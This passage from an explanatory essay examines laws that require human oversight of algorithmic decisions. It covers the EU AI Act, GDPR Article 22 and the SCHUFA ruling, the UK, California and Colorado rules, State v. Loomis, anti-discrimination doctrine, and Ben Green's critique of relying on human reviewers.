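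### Oversight under the European AI Act

The 2021 proposal that Gillis and colleagues cite became the EU's AI Act in 2024. Its strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include many that employers, lenders, benefits agencies, police forces and courts use to assess people. Under the current rule on human oversight, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the maker of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output in any particular case. The maker must also enable them to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on the system too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

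The article does not mention under-reliance or counting shared evidence twice, and the radiologists in the earlier experiment seem to have made both mistakes. A warning about over-reliance might have led them to give the AI's predictions even less weight. Awareness may not help much with over-reliance either. In the European experiment with recruiters and bankers, people who had read a warning about a discriminatory AI followed that AI about as often as others followed the fair one.

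Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and that the Act's drafting history does not explain the choice. They also think the Act puts too much of the responsibility on the system's maker. An office that uses the system must appoint competent overseers, but the Act requires the maker, who has no control over their workload or deadlines, to make them aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards under the Act should refer to current research on how people use AI.

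These duties are not yet binding. According to the law firm Garrigues, the high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

### When a score counts as the decision

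Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by statute, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person normally has the right to human intervention and to contest the result.

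The EU Court of Justice's 2023 judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* makes it harder for a bank to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off each refusal. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA gave her her score but didn't tell her how it had weighed the facts behind it, and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

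The EU court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient. The EU court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could not find out how the score worked, because SCHUFA would have no duty to tell her and the bank would not know. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies.

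The judgment does not define "strongly", and a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the court relied on the German court's description of what banks do. That description is about how often banks act in line with the score, which is different from how much the score influences them. The Dane County judge's decisions matched her tool's recommendation in about 75% of the hearings where she saw it and about 70% of those where she didn't, so the 75% alone would greatly overstate the tool's influence. A bank could measure a credit score's influence by having loan officers decide a random sample of applications without it.

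The ruling also makes a credit agency's legal position depend on how its clients use its scores. The same score might count as a decision when one bank applies it mechanically but only as evidence when another bank's staff read the file, and the agency may not know how a given bank uses it.

### Meaningful involvement in Britain

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and until recently it included the same general ban. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that ban. Erskine-Fox reports in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they inform people and let them make representations, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

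A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated assessment of a person's characteristics. The Act doesn't specify what the human must know or do, though ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. The privacy regulator consulted on draft guidance until 29 May 2026, according to the law firm Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. For London's councils, LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026) advises that a review must be timely, competent and more than a token gesture.

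The same section of the Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. The rules on entirely automated processing do not apply to their decisions if someone has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A caseworker who could have read the file but never did might satisfy that test, though she would probably fail the ordinary one.

### Human review in California and Colorado

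*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the rules of two American states that take effect on 1 January 2027. California's rules for automated decisions cover a business only if it uses a system to make significant decisions without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The radiologists would have met all three conditions, but the AI made no significant difference to their average accuracy.

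The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) also covers scores that only assist a person, as long as they are more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome. Someone who loses a job opportunity, a loan or a public benefit in a decision that used such a score can ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained and have the authority to override the decision. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, and not "default to the system output".

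The duty to consider primary evidence is valuable because it directs the reviewer to case information. But the right to a review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and only people who have received an unfavorable decision will use it. In lending, for example, reviewers will see mistaken denials but not mistaken approvals.

It is also hard to tell from a reviewer's record whether she routinely follows the machine. Suppose 10 of the machine's 100 refusals are wrong. A careful reviewer who finds every mistake upholds 90 refusals. A careless one who reverses 10 at random to look independent also upholds 90, but on average corrects only one mistake. An institution could tell them apart by giving both some old files with known outcomes and deliberately wrong scores.

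Colorado's new law replaced one from 2024 that never took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement of the earlier law in April 2026. *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (DLA Piper, 2026) explains that the new law drops the earlier law's requirement that users of AI take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Individual review is a poor substitute for that requirement, because a reviewer who sees one refusal can't see a pattern across thousands.

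Companies must also explain refusals. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would have required them to describe the roles of both the score and any human reviewer. In one of the draft's examples, an employer tells a rejected candidate that the automated score counted as much as the interviewers' scores. A company can easily say this if a formula combines the scores, but if a manager combines them in her head, the company may not know how much the automated score mattered. Asking her may not help, since few of the analysts in Anthropic's trial mentioned the agent when they explained their choices.

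The department revised the draft in October, and the attorney general has to adopt final rules by 1 January. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve more months. The attorney general has offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. EPIC, a privacy group, objects that the law exempts many industries and does not let individuals sue.

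### A secret score at sentencing

American courts have had to decide how judges may use risk scores in sentencing. The best-known case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge mentioned his high scores on COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not check the scores' accuracy because the tool's maker kept its method secret, that the scores were based on the behaviour of a group, and that the tool improperly used his gender.

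The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use such scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. The report that contains the score must include a warning to the judge that the method is secret, that the score is based on group data, that some studies suggest the tool overstates the risk posed by minority defendants, and that nobody had validated it for Wisconsin's population.

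These limits are hard to reconcile with using the score at all. The score is useless to the judge if it may never change the decision in a close case, but if it may, it will decide the outcome for some defendants, whatever other reasons the judge gives. The warnings are also inadequate because, as a 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* pointed out, a judge learns from them to be sceptical but not how sceptical to be. If she learns that a score may be too high for Black defendants, she needs to know by how much before she can correct it.

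### Why the law restricts protected characteristics

The Wisconsin court allowed the tool to use gender, accepting that this made the scores more accurate. Men reoffend more often than women on average, so a tool that ignores gender will tend to overestimate women's risk. In most other settings, American law does not treat accuracy as a sufficient reason to use gender.

In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court held that employers must treat people as individuals, even when a generalisation about their group is true. The department had made female employees pay almost 15% more into their pensions than men because women live longer on average. The court agreed that they do, but many women die earlier than the average man, and those women would pay more without receiving more. Group-aware predictions make this kind of generalisation precise,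 and the court's principle restricts its use.

Federal law forbids employers to treat job applicants differently because of race, sex, religion or national origin, and a separate law protects workers aged 40 and over. Since 1991, federal law has also prohibited adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race or sex. An employer who added points to each woman's score because a test underrated women would therefore run a serious legal risk.

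Lenders may not use race, sex, religion, national origin or marital status to judge whether someone is creditworthy. Age is a partial exception, and the rules allow scoring systems to use it more freely than loan officers can. A statistically sound scoring system may use age if it doesn't count being 62 or older against an applicant. A loan officer using her own judgement may consider age only where it bears on a specific aspect of creditworthiness, such as whether the applicant's income will fall at retirement before the loan ends.

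In criminal justice, the main limit is the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Courts almost never allow the government to treat people differently because of race, and they require a strong justification for doing so because of sex. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), Oklahoma defended a law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. According to the state's figures, police had arrested 2% of young men and 0.18% of young women for drunk driving. Young men were about eleven times as likely to be arrested, but 98% had not been, and the Supreme Court struck the law down. Loomis challenged the use of gender as a violation of his right to a fair procedure, so his case did not settle whether equal protection allows risk tools to use gender.

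In European law, by contrast, Article 22 of the GDPR restricts the use of ethnic origin, religion, health and other sensitive data in automated decisions, but not the use of age or sex. Other rules restrict some uses of age and sex. In 2011, for example, the Court of Justice ruled against letting insurers charge men and women different prices.

### A lawful prediction and a biased official

When a person makes the final decision, these rules can rule out a prediction that would reduce her bias. The recruiter in the earlier example marked older applicants down by 12 points, and a prediction that used age would have cut that markdown to about 4. But that prediction would lower every older applicant's score because of age, which the law forbids.

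The recruiter's own 12-point penalty is also illegal, but it is harder to prove than an input to the model. An input appears in the model's documentation, and a lawyer can show exactly how it affected each applicant. The recruiter's belief leaves no such record, and a rejected applicant sees only the decision in their own case. A firm that wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has a reason to choose the prediction that leaves the larger disparity.

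The conflict is sharper for race. The race-aware admissions algorithm described earlier admitted more Black students and predicted grades more accurately. Since the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against Harvard and the University of North Carolina, an American college that used race this way would almost certainly lose in court. A court would probably reject the defense that the college sincerely meant to correct for bias among its admissions staff.

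The law allows more use of group data before anyone scores an individual. The legal scholar Pauline Kim argued in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that designers can often lawfully consider race when they look for biased data or choose between models, because this does not give any applicant a different score for being Black or white. The AI Act allows developers to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. An institution could also hide an applicant's group from its staff. These methods avoid most of the legal risk, but they don't directly correct an official's beliefs about a group she can still identify.

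American rules generally forbid lenders to ask applicants about race or sex, with exceptions for mortgages and some internal tests. This can make it difficult to identify a loan officer who discriminates by race, because the bank may have to guess applicants' race before it can compare how its officers treat them.

### The retreat from disparate impact

American law also addresses unequal results through the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a practice can be illegal if it disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The Supreme Court recognised the doctrine for employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote it into the employment statute in 1991. The doctrine suits decisions that combine a person and a machine, because a claimant can challenge the results without proving what an official believed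 or what went into the score.

The federal government has largely stopped using the disparate-impact doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give cases based on it low priority and to avoid the doctrine as far as the law allows. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing it from the lending rules. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive its funding, which include many police forces and courts.

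An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still bring these claims themselves. Some states also have similar laws. But few individuals have the data to show that officials follow a score more often for one group than for another. During the same period, Colorado dropped its requirement to prevent algorithmic discrimination. An American institution may now face less official pressure to measure disparities in its final decisions, but it is still barred from using protected characteristics to reduce them.

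### Green's case against relying on oversight

The most influential criticism of oversight rules is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies. Some banned fully automated decisions, some required that officials keep their discretion, and some tried to make human involvement meaningful, for example through explanations or warnings about automation bias.

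Green argued that these policies rely on people to judge a prediction's quality and decide when to override it, but that research shows people often do both badly and explanations do not reliably help. He concluded that oversight rules can do harm, because they give agencies a reason to adopt tools that would otherwise look too dangerous. When a flawed tool leads to a bad decision, the rules also let the agency blame the caseworker who failed to stop it, although she chose neither the tool nor her workload. Johannes Walter, a German economics researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, similarly objects that too many people see oversight "as a panacea".

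Other scholars accept much of the evidence but don't conclude that oversight is bound to fail. Johann Laux proposed in 2023 that institutions should be designed around distrust of their overseers, with limited terms, group decisions and outside review. Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues argued in 2024 that effective oversight requires an overseer with the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, control over her own conduct and suitable intentions. On this view, oversight may have failed in experiments only because people lacked one of these. But skill at weighing a prediction seems to be a separate requirement, because the radiologists had the first two and paid attention to the AI, and they still combined the evidence badly.

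Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argued in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that besides catching errors, a person may be there to treat someone with dignity, to justify a decision, or to slow the process down. A defendant may reasonably want a judge to hear him even if her predictions are no better than a machine's. The paper's argument is a good defence of human decisions, but a legislature that relies on it can't also count the human as protection against a faulty tool.

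The evidence from real institutions is more mixed than Green's argument suggests. The Dane County judge did better than her tool, and the child protection teams in the Colorado trial made better choices with their tool. But most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm they overrode. So people can sometimes do what the law expects, but an agency can't assume that its staff will.

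That uncertainty supports Green's proposal. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and could refuse approval. Under most current rules, an agency can satisfy the law by appointing a trained person with the power to overrule the algorithm.

How many cases an agency needs for that evidence depends on the size of the effect it wants to detect. Suppose officials decide 80% of cases correctly without a tool. To have a good chance (80%) of detecting a rise to 90% in a randomised trial, the agency would need about 200 cases with the tool and 200 without. To detect a rise to 82%, it would need about 6,000 of each, all with trustworthy outcomes. A small county could therefore detect a serious failure of oversight but not a slight benefit, for which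 it would have to rely on evidence from places with similar staff and cases.

Green's proposal also requires more evidence for a new tool than anyone has required for the officials it would assist. If unaided judges are inaccurate or biased, defendants will continue to face those judges while an agency gathers proof, which could take a long time. An agency could reduce this problem by using the tool in a random share of cases during the trial, as Dane County did, and by publishing how its officials performed without it.
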